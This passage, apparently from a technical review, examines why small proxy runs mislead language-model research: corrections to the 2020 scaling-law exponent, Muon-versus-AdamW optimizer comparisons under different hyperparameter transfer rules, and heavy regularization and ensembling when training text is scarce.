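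Researchers usually begin a run with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually, a phase called warmup. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps at every model size. Each step covered 524,288 tokens, so the warmup took about 1.57 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model of 5 million parameters needs 100 million tokens, so its training would end 6% of the way through warmup, with the learning rate still far too low.

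Small models therefore did best with far more text than they would otherwise have needed, because only a long run reached a useful learning rate. Larger models needed a long run anyway. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup to one token per parameter, the exponent relating the best model size to compute fell from 0.706 to 0.602.

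Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the problem was how the learning rate declined. Researchers normally lower it as a run progresses, but the 2020 study spread this decline over 131 billion tokens whatever the budget, so the short runs that mattered for the scaling law ended before the rate had fallen much. However, matching the decline to each budget only reduced the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571, and Porian and colleagues' final setup agreed with Chinchilla without any decline. Lowering the learning rate reduced the loss, increasingly so at larger budgets, but it was not necessary for finding the right split between model size and data.

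*Agentic Large Language Models* gives another explanation, that the 2020 study relied on the early part of training runs instead of finished ones. The experiments by Porian and colleagues count against this, because in their final setup they also took measurements partway through runs and still found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

### Settings that suited only the larger models

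The last correction was to tune hyperparameters for each model size. With 524,288 tokens in every batch, a model of 5 million parameters trained at the Chinchilla ratio would be updated only about 190 times. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in models of 5 to 108 million parameters and fitted a rule for how each changes with model size. They also changed a setting of the AdamW optimizer so that it averaged over more past steps, because small batches give noisier updates.

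With these settings, the exponent was 0.497 on one text dataset and 0.518 on the other. Extrapolating to Chinchilla's compute gave model sizes within 15% of Chinchilla's. Pearce and Song saw a similar effect in their much smaller models. Their exponent was 0.58 when they used a single learning rate for all the models and 0.49 when they used the best rate for each.

The shorter warmup and the tuning each lowered the loss of the runs that used the least compute by as much as 0.5, but made little difference to those that used the most. A researcher could not have seen the problem by plotting loss against compute, because two errors almost canceled. Poor settings made the loss of small runs too high, and leaving the output layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. The curve therefore looked nearly the same before and after all the corrections.

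Larger experiments would have reduced all these errors, as Porian and colleagues acknowledge, but careful small ones were enough. Their search for good hyperparameters took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/2,800 of Gopher's training compute, and they later concluded that a search using one-fourteenth as much compute would have given similar settings.

The problem also occurs outside language modeling. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) describes models that classify sprays of particles from a collider. The best learning rate and batch size changed with the length of training, so a researcher who fixed them would confuse the effect of scale with the effect of increasingly unsuitable settings. With both tuned at every compute budget, the best model size and amount of data again grew almost equally.

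### How many settings a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated how much tuning small models need. They drew random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each size. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

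Other refinements had less effect on whether a scaling law appeared, but they made it more precise. For example, lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%.

Small models need so many attempts because few random draws come within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share is 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million, so four draws have a 28% chance of including at least one that close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Even a draw that close may be too poor for comparing methods. At roughly four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, much more than the usual difference between two competing ideas.

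A precise comparison needs more draws when more hyperparameters matter. Near the best settings, loss rises with the square of the distance from them. If γ hyperparameters matter, the share of draws within ε of the lowest achievable loss is proportional to ε^(γ/2), so the best of M draws exceeds that loss by an amount proportional to M^(−2/γ).

In an example from Lourie and colleagues that ignores random variation between runs, 100 draws are enough when two hyperparameters matter, and the same accuracy takes only 14 when one matters and 858 when three do. In their experiments, the effective number of hyperparameters fell to one as models grew. They therefore expect that a researcher who tunes a small model thoroughly can carry its settings to a larger one with a simple rule.

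Thorough tuning takes little compute at small sizes because compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model. One run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 combinations of settings at 4 million parameters takes 1/256 of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run.

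### The dispute over counting

Lourie and colleagues disagree with the 2020 study's critics about how much it matters how parameters are counted. They tried six ways of counting, with and without the embedding, the output layer and the compute used by attention, and each gave a reasonable scaling law. This is surprising at first, because their models were small enough for the embedding and output layer to dominate the count.

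The two findings may be compatible. A formula can predict loss well under several ways of counting and still imply different splits between parameters and text. Pearce and Song, and Porian and colleagues, measured that split. A researcher deciding how large to build the next model can't ignore the issue, though one comparing the loss of two architectures may be able to.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* is consistent with this reading. It found that counting the Chinchilla models' parameters in different ways hardly changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. But the ratio was sensitive to additive errors, such as subtracting a fixed number of parameters from every model. Leaving out the embedding is close to an additive error because the embedding grows much more slowly than the rest of the model, and the omission has the largest effect when the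 models are tiny.

The share of the error attributed to each cause also depends on the order of the corrections. In the sequence above, tuning came last and reduced the exponent by about 0.1. When Porian and colleagues tuned the models without correcting the counting or the warmup, the exponent was 0.717. Tuning alone removed about a third of the error and brought the exponent close to the adjusted figure of 0.73 from 2020.

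### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that took researchers years to settle, which was where to put a Transformer's normalization layers. These layers rescale the numbers that pass through the model. The original design placed them after each layer's main computation (post-norm), and most current models place them before it (pre-norm). Researchers moved them in 2018 because post-norm models needed careful tuning. A 2019 study favored pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data, and the question stayed open until a theoretical analysis in 2020.

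To test whether researchers could have found the answer with small runs, Lourie and colleagues trained 128 random configurations of pre-norm at each of three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters). Post-norm was harder to tune, so they trained about 500 configurations of it at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The whole experiment used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters.

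Before comparing the losses, they found that good settings became much more common as pre-norm models grew, but only slightly more common for post-norm models, where many configurations remained stuck at a worse loss. Models with equal loss also scored similarly on simple tests, whichever their design, so a lower loss was a fair sign of a better model.

Pre-norm scaled better over the tested sizes. The extra configurations tried for post-norm make this result more convincing, but post-norm's scaling law still fitted less well, and more tuning might have improved it. That possibility may not change a developer's decision, because a design that is better in theory is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it.

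Which design Lourie and colleagues predicted would do better at larger scales depended on whether they assumed both had the same irreducible loss. With one shared value, pre-norm stayed ahead. When they fitted a separate value for each design, the curves crossed at a scale beyond any they had tested, and post-norm did better from there on.

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that every model has the same irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a property of the text, which would make it the same for every model. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, it also depends on the architecture and the optimizer. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm mainly because it was easier to tune and did better near the measured data. But they already knew the accepted answer, and a researcher in 2018 would have had less reason to distrust the crossing curves.

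### Why long extrapolations are unreliable

At large enough scales, two fitted scaling laws differ mostly in their estimates of irreducible loss, because the other terms shrink toward zero. Small models give poor estimates of irreducible loss because their own losses are still far above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

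Even when the irreducible loss is known, tuning errors have a larger effect the further a scaling law is extrapolated. Lourie and colleagues derive how an error at one model size affects the prediction at another when the reducible loss follows a power law. With four sizes, each double the last, a 1% error at 34 million parameters becomes a 1.6% error at 268 million and about 5% at 1 trillion. At the exponent of the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 5% difference in reducible loss is equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute, as much as many real improvements provide.

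## Why Muon's speedup over AdamW shrinks in some studies and holds in others

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a model's parameters after each batch of text. Researchers have proposed many replacements, typically reporting that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Most of their evidence came from small runs.

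Muon, introduced in 2024, is the best known of these replacements. Two careful studies disagree about whether its advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. In one, the speedup from Muon and similar optimizers fell from up to 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. In the other, the speedup stayed near 1.4x over almost the same range of model sizes. The most likely reason is that the two groups set the larger models' hyperparameters differently, although batch size may also have contributed.

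### How AdamW and Muon update a model

After each batch, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. But gradients in a language model differ greatly in size from one part of the model to another, as Ranganath explains in *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026). AdamW therefore keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and changes the parameter w as follows:

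w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × m/(√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay coefficient and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for all parameters. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies the weight decay.

AdamW treats every parameter separately, although most of them belong to matrices that transform one list of numbers into another. Muon updates each matrix as a whole. Its running average of the gradient is a matrix M, which has a factorization M = UΣVᵀ. U and V contain sets of perpendicular directions, and Σ gives the strength of M along each. Muon discards Σ:

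W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η × UVᵀ

The update is then equally strong in every direction, so a few directions can't dominate it. An exact factorization would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications. Developers usually train the embedding and the output layer with AdamW instead.

Shampoo and SOAP, two other matrix-based optimizers, keep running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient, to track how its rows and columns vary together. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by inverse powers of these averages. SOAP uses them to rotate the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the result back. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo's update becomes UVᵀ, the form of Muon's update, if its averages cover only the current gradient.

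### Weak baselines and unsuitable settings

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026, first released in September 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters at 1x to 8x Chinchilla, but tried only the most promising optimizers at the largest size. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different token counts and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match an alternative's loss. The speedup is that number divided by the tokens the alternative used. It is a compute-equivalent gain that leaves out the optimizer's own calculations, which earlier work put at under 10% of each step for well-written code.

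Many of the claimed speedups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers tested their optimizers on models of about 100 million parameters against AdamW with GPT-3's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Tuning only that rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those the papers reported. In one small-model setting that Wen and colleagues tuned, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times GPT-3's.

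To avoid this error, they tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent, changing one hyperparameter at a time. They tried a range of values, kept a new one if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast in models under 520 million parameters, while those that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2 times.

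Using the same settings for both methods can also make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion (which uses only the sign of each step) and 0.5 for Kron (another matrix-based method). With the conventional 0.1, Kron would have lost to AdamW.

Default settings can favor one method in the same way. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, examined an earlier finding that SOAP beat AdamW. The earlier work used very little weight decay, lowered the learning rate to only 10% of its peak by the end of training, and added an extra term to the loss. When Semenov and colleagues trained 583-million-parameter models with a weight decay of 0.1, a final learning rate at 1% of the peak and no extra term, AdamW beat SOAP.

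Muon itself had poor settings at first, so a laboratory that tested only the original version might have rejected a good idea. That version applied no weight decay to the matrices it updated, and Semenov and colleagues found that adding it greatly improved the results at 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. Muon's steps also differed in size from AdamW's steps in the rest of the model. According to *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026), this mismatch caused disappointing results in large language models, and later researchers corrected it by rescaling UVᵀ based on the size of the matrix.

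### Why loss curves cross during a run

Comparing two optimizers partway through training can also make the worse one look better. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell toward the end of a run. Some optimizers improved quickly at first and then leveled off. Changing only the weight decay could likewise make the loss fall faster early on but end higher.

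Large steps help explain the crossings, because a method with larger effective steps can look worse for most of a run and still finish ahead. While the learning rate is high, large steps move the parameters further but also keep the loss up, because they repeatedly overshoot. Once the learning rate falls, the overshooting stops and the loss drops quickly.

*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) tested this explanation on two versions of Muon, one with ordinary weight decay and one that held the overall size of each matrix fixed. The fixed-size version started more slowly but later overtook the other. The researchers reproduced part of this behavior by adjusting the ordinary version's learning rate at every step to match how far the fixed-size version turned each matrix. Step size therefore seems to account for much of the difference, and the researchers found little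 sign that either version's update directions were better.

Stopping every run at the same point does not fully solve the problem, because the best optimizer also depends on how much text the model is trained on. Muon did best in Wen and colleagues' runs at 1x to 4x the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 8x. At 16x, SOAP beat Muon in both the 130- and 300-million-parameter models. Wen and colleagues suspect that the running averages of squared gradients, which SOAP and Kron keep and Muon does not, become more useful in long runs. Since developers often train well beyond the Chinchilla ratio, a test at 1x could lead them to choose the wrong matrix-based optimizer.

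### The study in which the speedup shrank

Wen and colleagues could not run a full hyperparameter search for every optimizer at every size, so they searched six small settings and identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale. They tuned only those in six larger settings. They then fitted a formula to each of these hyperparameters and used it to choose the values for models of 1.2 billion parameters.

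Matrix-based optimizers had their largest speedup over AdamW, up to 1.4x, at 130 million parameters. The speedup fell to about 1.3x in the next larger models and 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon and SOAP were hardly better than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW, and their lower loss no longer improved test scores. With 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten tests and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98%. Scaling laws fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

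If this trend is real, Muon outperforms AdamW in proxy runs but loses that advantage at frontier scale. But the same trend would appear if Muon's hyperparameters became less suitable as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues tested that possibility.

### How μP sets the learning rate

Qiu and colleagues chose learning rates with μP (maximal update parameterization), a theory of how hyperparameters should change as a model becomes wider. It mainly requires each update to change the output of every layer by about the same amount at any width. Training becomes unstable if the change grows with width, and wide models learn too slowly if it shrinks.

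Suppose a layer multiplies an input x, made up of d_in numbers each about 1 in size, by a matrix W to produce d_out outputs. For a single training example, the gradient of W is δxᵀ, where δ gives the effect of each output on the loss. In a wide network, each entry of δ is about 1/d_out in size. The next step in the theory is to work out how much an update changes the layer's output for another input, x′.

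AdamW's first step changes every parameter by about η, up or down, because dividing by √v removes the size of the gradient. Each output is a sum over d_in inputs, and the changes to its terms partly add up instead of cancelling, because x and x′ have passed through the same earlier layers and have much in common. The output therefore changes by about η × d_in, so η must fall as 1/d_in to keep that change constant.

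For Muon, the gradient has only one direction, so UVᵀ is δxᵀ divided by the lengths of δ and x. Multiplying it by x′ gives an output change of

η × δ(x·x′) / (|δ| × |x|)

Each entry of δ is about 1/d_out, x·x′ is about d_in, |δ| is about 1/√d_out and |x| is about √d_in. The change in each output is therefore about η × √(d_in/d_out), so η must be proportional to √(d_out/d_in). When all of a model's layers widen together, this ratio stays the same in the hidden layers, and so does Muon's learning rate.

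If a model becomes three times as wide, AdamW's learning rate in the hidden layers should therefore fall to a third of its original value, while Muon's should not change.

Weight decay makes the difference more important. At each step, it removes a fraction ηλ of every parameter, and Qiu and colleagues found in experiments that this fraction should fall as 1/width for all the optimizers they tested. AdamW's learning rate falls as 1/width, so a constant λ works well. Muon's learning rate stays constant, so λ must fall as 1/width instead. Researchers who keep λ constant for both optimizers give AdamW a nearly ideal setting but apply too much weight decay to Muon in wide models.

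Weight decay matters so much partly because normalization layers cancel out the overall size of many of a model's matrices, so only their direction affects the result. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that a step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay limits the size of the matrices and so controls how fast they turn. In the paper's simplified model, this speed depends mainly on ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

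### The study in which the speedup held

Qiu and colleagues used the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues but reported the sizes as 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They thoroughly tuned AdamW and three matrix-based optimizers (Muon, SOAP and Shampoo) on the smallest model, then set the hyperparameters for the larger models by rule. With μP learning rates and weight decay proportional to 1/width, all three matrix-based optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size.

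Muon's speedup disappeared quickly when the learning rate and weight decay stayed constant as the models grew. Muon also needed both parts of the scaling rule, since removing either one hurt its performance. Scaling Muon's learning rate and weight decay by the rule that works for AdamW reduced its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters to below 1.1x, about what Wen and colleagues had measured.

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
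|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1x to 8x Chinchilla | 1x Chinchilla |
| Tokens per batch | At least 400,000 | About 130,000 |
| Settings for the largest models | Formula fitted to tuned smaller models | μP and weight decay proportional to 1/width |
| Muon's weight decay coefficient | Constant | Falls with width |
| Speedup in the smallest models | Up to 1.4x | About 1.4x |
| Speedup in the largest models | About 1.1x | About 1.4x |

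A poor transfer rule is easy to overlook because the small comparison is fair and the rule may work well for the old method. A developer would see the new method's advantage shrink with scale and have no obvious reason to suspect the hyperparameters.

### What the two studies leave unresolved

Constant weight decay may not explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues fitted Muon's learning rate to tuned models of several sizes instead of using the faulty rules that Qiu and colleagues tested. A lower learning rate could have offset some of the excess weight decay. They also checked that a single weight decay value kept Muon's loss within 0.0064 of the best they found in the six small settings, with models of up to 520 million parameters.

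Those margins are small but not negligible. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, then at a loss of about 3, a 1.4x speedup lowers the loss by 0.050 and a 1.1x speedup lowers it by 0.014. The two studies' results therefore differ by about 0.036, just over 1% of the loss. A penalty of 0.0064 would account for less than a fifth of this difference, though the penalty could grow in wider models.

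Wen and colleagues also ran only one direct test of the formulas they used to predict settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They ran a full search at that size for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but they ran no such search for Muon. Qiu and colleagues did check their largest models, and doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay never improved the results for any of the four optimizers.

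Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters was also about 1.1x in the shorter runs of Wen and colleagues, so differences in run length do not explain the disagreement. Batch size, training text and tokenizer remain possible causes. A full hyperparameter search for both optimizers at the largest size, including Muon's weight decay, would help tell these causes apart.

The follow-up by Wen and colleagues, which has the same lead author as the first study, attributes the shrinking speedup to constant weight decay, and its results support that explanation. It replaces weight decay with Hyperball, a method that holds the size of each matrix and each update fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. Ordinary Muon was still only about 10% faster. But Hyperball changes the method, so the results don't show what ordinary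 Muon would achieve with better settings.

Neither of the two original studies shows what happens at frontier scale. Their largest models were only three times as wide as their smallest. Qiu and colleagues caution that μP may need correcting when width changes by more than a factor of ten, since larger experiments with Adam found that μP could set the learning rate much too high. The theory also assumes a fixed number of training steps, while large models normally train for longer.

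### Why a third study ranked Muon lower

Semenov and colleagues reached a different ranking from both. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, and AdEMAMix and MARS, neither of which is matrix-based, performed best at the largest size. AdEMAMix adds a slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS corrects each gradient to reduce its random variation. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but Muon clearly beat MARS in their experiments.

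Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively on small models with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradient estimates, so methods that average out the noise have an advantage. Gradients from batches of 400,000 tokens or more have less noise to remove.

But this doesn't explain the results at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of 1 million tokens. Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. At a similar model size, they had found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues had also tuned Muon's embedding learning rate separately.

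Semenov and colleagues also tuned settings in short runs, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and reused them in longer ones. Their experiments show that this can go wrong. A weight decay of 0.5 beat the usual 0.1 in every run except the longest, where 0.1 was better. At 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla ratio but did worse than AdamW in longer ones.

Later experiments confirmed that batch size alone can change the ranking of optimizers. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained small models on 1.7 billion tokens and tuned five optimizers separately at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by as much as 0.012. At 2 million, Shampoo had the lowest loss and SOAP came third, 0.021 higher. Muon was slightly ahead of Shampoo at 512,000 tokens and slightly behind it at 2 million.

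Dang and colleagues explain the reversals as a trade-off between speed and noise. An optimizer can make faster progress by taking larger steps in parameter directions where the loss changes slowly, but this also magnifies the gradient noise. Large batches reduce that noise. They also leave fewer updates for the same amount of text, so each update has to reduce the loss more. Both effects favor methods that take larger steps in those directions.

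They also tried 216 rules for adjusting the hyperparameters of a combined Muon and AdamW optimizer when the batch size increases. For batches of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the best rule raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. At 1 and 2 million tokens, keeping the learning rate constant and raising the weight decay worked better.

This is a serious problem for proxy runs because large runs use much bigger batches. Khona and colleagues used a baseline batch of 25 million tokens, about 190 times as large as Qiu and colleagues' batch. Small batches may lead researchers to underestimate Muon in particular. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) attributes much of Muon's advantage to its efficient use of data at large batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues expect their 1.4x speedup to be a lower bound for the same reason.

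### Larger runs in 2026

Experiments published in 2026 went well beyond 1.4 billion parameters, and Muon stayed ahead of AdamW in most of them. In Wen and colleagues' follow-up, at 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens (about the Chinchilla ratio), Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. At the loss the Chinchilla formula predicts for such a model, this improvement is equivalent to using roughly 1.5 to 2 times the compute, depending on whether the calculation includes the irreducible loss. However, the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so the AdamW baseline may have been weak.

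Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active per token. Their largest runs took about 5 × 10²² FLOP. In a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same batch size. It also raised the average math score from 79.65% to 82.52%, and coding scores hardly changed. With larger batches, AdamW became unstable and less efficient, while Muon continued to train well.

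The comparison at 72 billion parameters is harder to interpret. Muon had a lower loss and a higher average coding score (63.48% against 58.97%), but AdamW scored higher in math (84.04% against 80.79%). The Muon run also used batches twice as large and built up to them gradually, so the optimizer was not the only difference. Throughout the study, Khona and colleagues matched the size of Muon's and SOAP's updates to AdamW's instead of tuning each optimizer's learning rate. This saves compute, but a learning rate chosen for AdamW may not be the best one for Muon or SOAP.

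They also found that the standard version of SOAP became unstable with large batches, because it recalculates its coordinates only every few steps and leaves out the current gradient. The resulting oscillations died away in a model with 621 million parameters but ruined the training of one with 8 billion. Recalculating at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted scaling laws to Muon and AdamW and found nearly identical exponents of about 0.05. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a given loss, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. These results agree with Qiu and colleagues' finding of a steady gain, though the estimate applies only within the fitted range.

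*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) suggests that Qiu and colleagues' rules may not be enough for much larger runs. It compared ordinary Muon, with learning rate and weight decay set by those rules, against a version that keeps matrix sizes fixed. The fixed-size version was 1.58 times as efficient at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its lead had grown steadily with scale.

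Part of that growing lead may come from run length. In the same experiments, the best learning rate for the fixed-size version fell by about 20% with each doubling of the training text, and μP does not adjust for this. If ordinary Muon needs a similar reduction, the baseline's learning rate became less suitable as the runs grew longer. Earlier work found the same trend for AdamW, so omitting the adjustment could distort either optimizer's results in a comparison.

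Developers have adopted Muon in some very large models. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, used a variant that also limits attention scores, which ordinary Muon can make too large in large models. DeepSeek-V4 used Muon with a more accurate approximation of UVᵀ. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), a study of models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, predicts that the usual approximation will fail in some late layers at frontier scale. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 show that Muon can work at that scale, but without comparable AdamW runs they do not show how much compute it saves.

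### Speed, tuning effort and fine-tuning

Muon can reach a lower loss than AdamW on the same number of tokens without training faster, because its matrix multiplications take time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers on two small language models and two image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on the language models when measured by training time. Muon's own calculations took more than half of that time in the version tested, so better code could change the result.

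The same problem appeared in much larger models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW took less time to reach the same intermediate losses.

AdamW may also be the better choice for a developer who can't do much tuning. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* simulated drawing once at random from each optimizer's candidate settings. On average, Muon's result was 13.66% worse than its best available result, and AdamW's was 7.52% worse than its own best.

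Finally, the optimizer with the lower pretraining loss may not produce the better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with each optimizer after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. Muon did better when the models had seen little pretraining text, but AdamW did better once they had seen enough. Larger models reached this crossover at fewer tokens per parameter, so a short test on a small model would favor Muon even where AdamW would be better at scale.

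## Why heavy regularization helps when data are scarce

A small training run can also mislead researchers if it uses too little text. A model that goes over the same text many times starts to memorize it, so methods that discourage memorization, known as regularization, can lower the loss substantially. A frontier model sees each of its trillions of tokens about once, so it has much less memorization to correct and these methods help it less.

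In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much heavy regularization can help when text is scarce. They limited the text because they expect developers to have far more compute than text in the future.

### How a model overfits

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the training text more probable. Some adjustments capture patterns that also occur in other text, such as grammar, while others only help the model reproduce particular passages. When every batch is new, the training loss measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text, and memorizing a passage hardly lowers it. Memorization does lower the training loss when passages are repeated, so researchers also track validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. If validation loss rises while training loss falls, the model is overfitting.

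A few passes do little harm. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, use a formula from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as P passes over U unique tokens:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(P−1)/R))

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R at about 15 for ordinary language models. At that value, four passes over the unique text are worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, 16 passes are worth about 10 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

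Under this formula, extra passes can be useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues found that extra passes eventually do harm, and note that Muennighoff and colleagues had left out most runs that overfit. *Practical Scaling Laws* adds an overfitting term, c × N^γ/D^δ, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of unique tokens. A larger model has more capacity but also a larger overfitting term, so there is a best model size for each amount of text. The constants depend on the training recipe, including its regularization.

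### Three ways to limit overfitting

Because weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of every parameter at each step (the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient), the effect of any one batch fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, one pass took about 800 steps. The best run with the usual coefficient of 0.1 had a peak learning rate of 0.001, so a batch's effect took about 10,000 steps to fade, longer than the whole run. With a coefficient of 1.6 and a learning rate of 0.003, it faded in about 200 steps, or a quarter of a pass. The model then largely forgets a passage before it returns, whereas patterns that occur throughout the text are constantly reinforced. (The effect lasts longer toward the end of a run, when the learning rate falls.)

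Dropout sets a random fraction p of the numbers inside the network to zero at each training step and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p) to preserve their average. The model can't depend on any exact combination of those numbers, which makes memorization harder.

Ensembling means training several models and averaging their predictions. The models start from different random parameters and process the text in different orders, so they make somewhat different errors, and averaging cancels part of them. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that a single model tends to learn only some of the features useful for prediction, while separately trained models learn different ones.

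### The experiment with 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They trained Transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest being 140 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for that much text.

They began with a standard recipe, keeping weight decay at 0.1 and tuning the learning rate and number of passes for each model size. The best loss was about 3.75, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time until no change helped.

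| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Best weight decay | Best number of passes | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With these settings, larger models always did better. The loss followed 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so the predicted loss for a single model of unlimited size is 3.43. At a weight decay of 0.1, the largest model was badly regularized, and a researcher who kept that setting would have concluded that the model was too big for the text.

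The settings also had to change with model size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay for all four models, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. When they used the smallest model's 16 passes over the data for all four, the improvement leveled off much sooner.

The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models fell toward a floor of 3.34 as models were added, and three models were enough to beat the 3.43 floor for a single model. Training each model for twice as many passes with half the weight decay lowered the ensemble's floor to 3.27. Those settings make each model overfit more, which hurts a single model but helps a large ensemble, where averaging removes much of the damage. A researcher who tuned the settings on one model would have chosen the wrong ones for the ensemble.

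| Recipe | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best model size | 3.75 | 1x |
| One regularized model, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29x |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | not reported |
| The same, with retuned members | 3.27 | not reported |
| Unlimited ensemble, unlimited model size | 3.17 | 5.17x |

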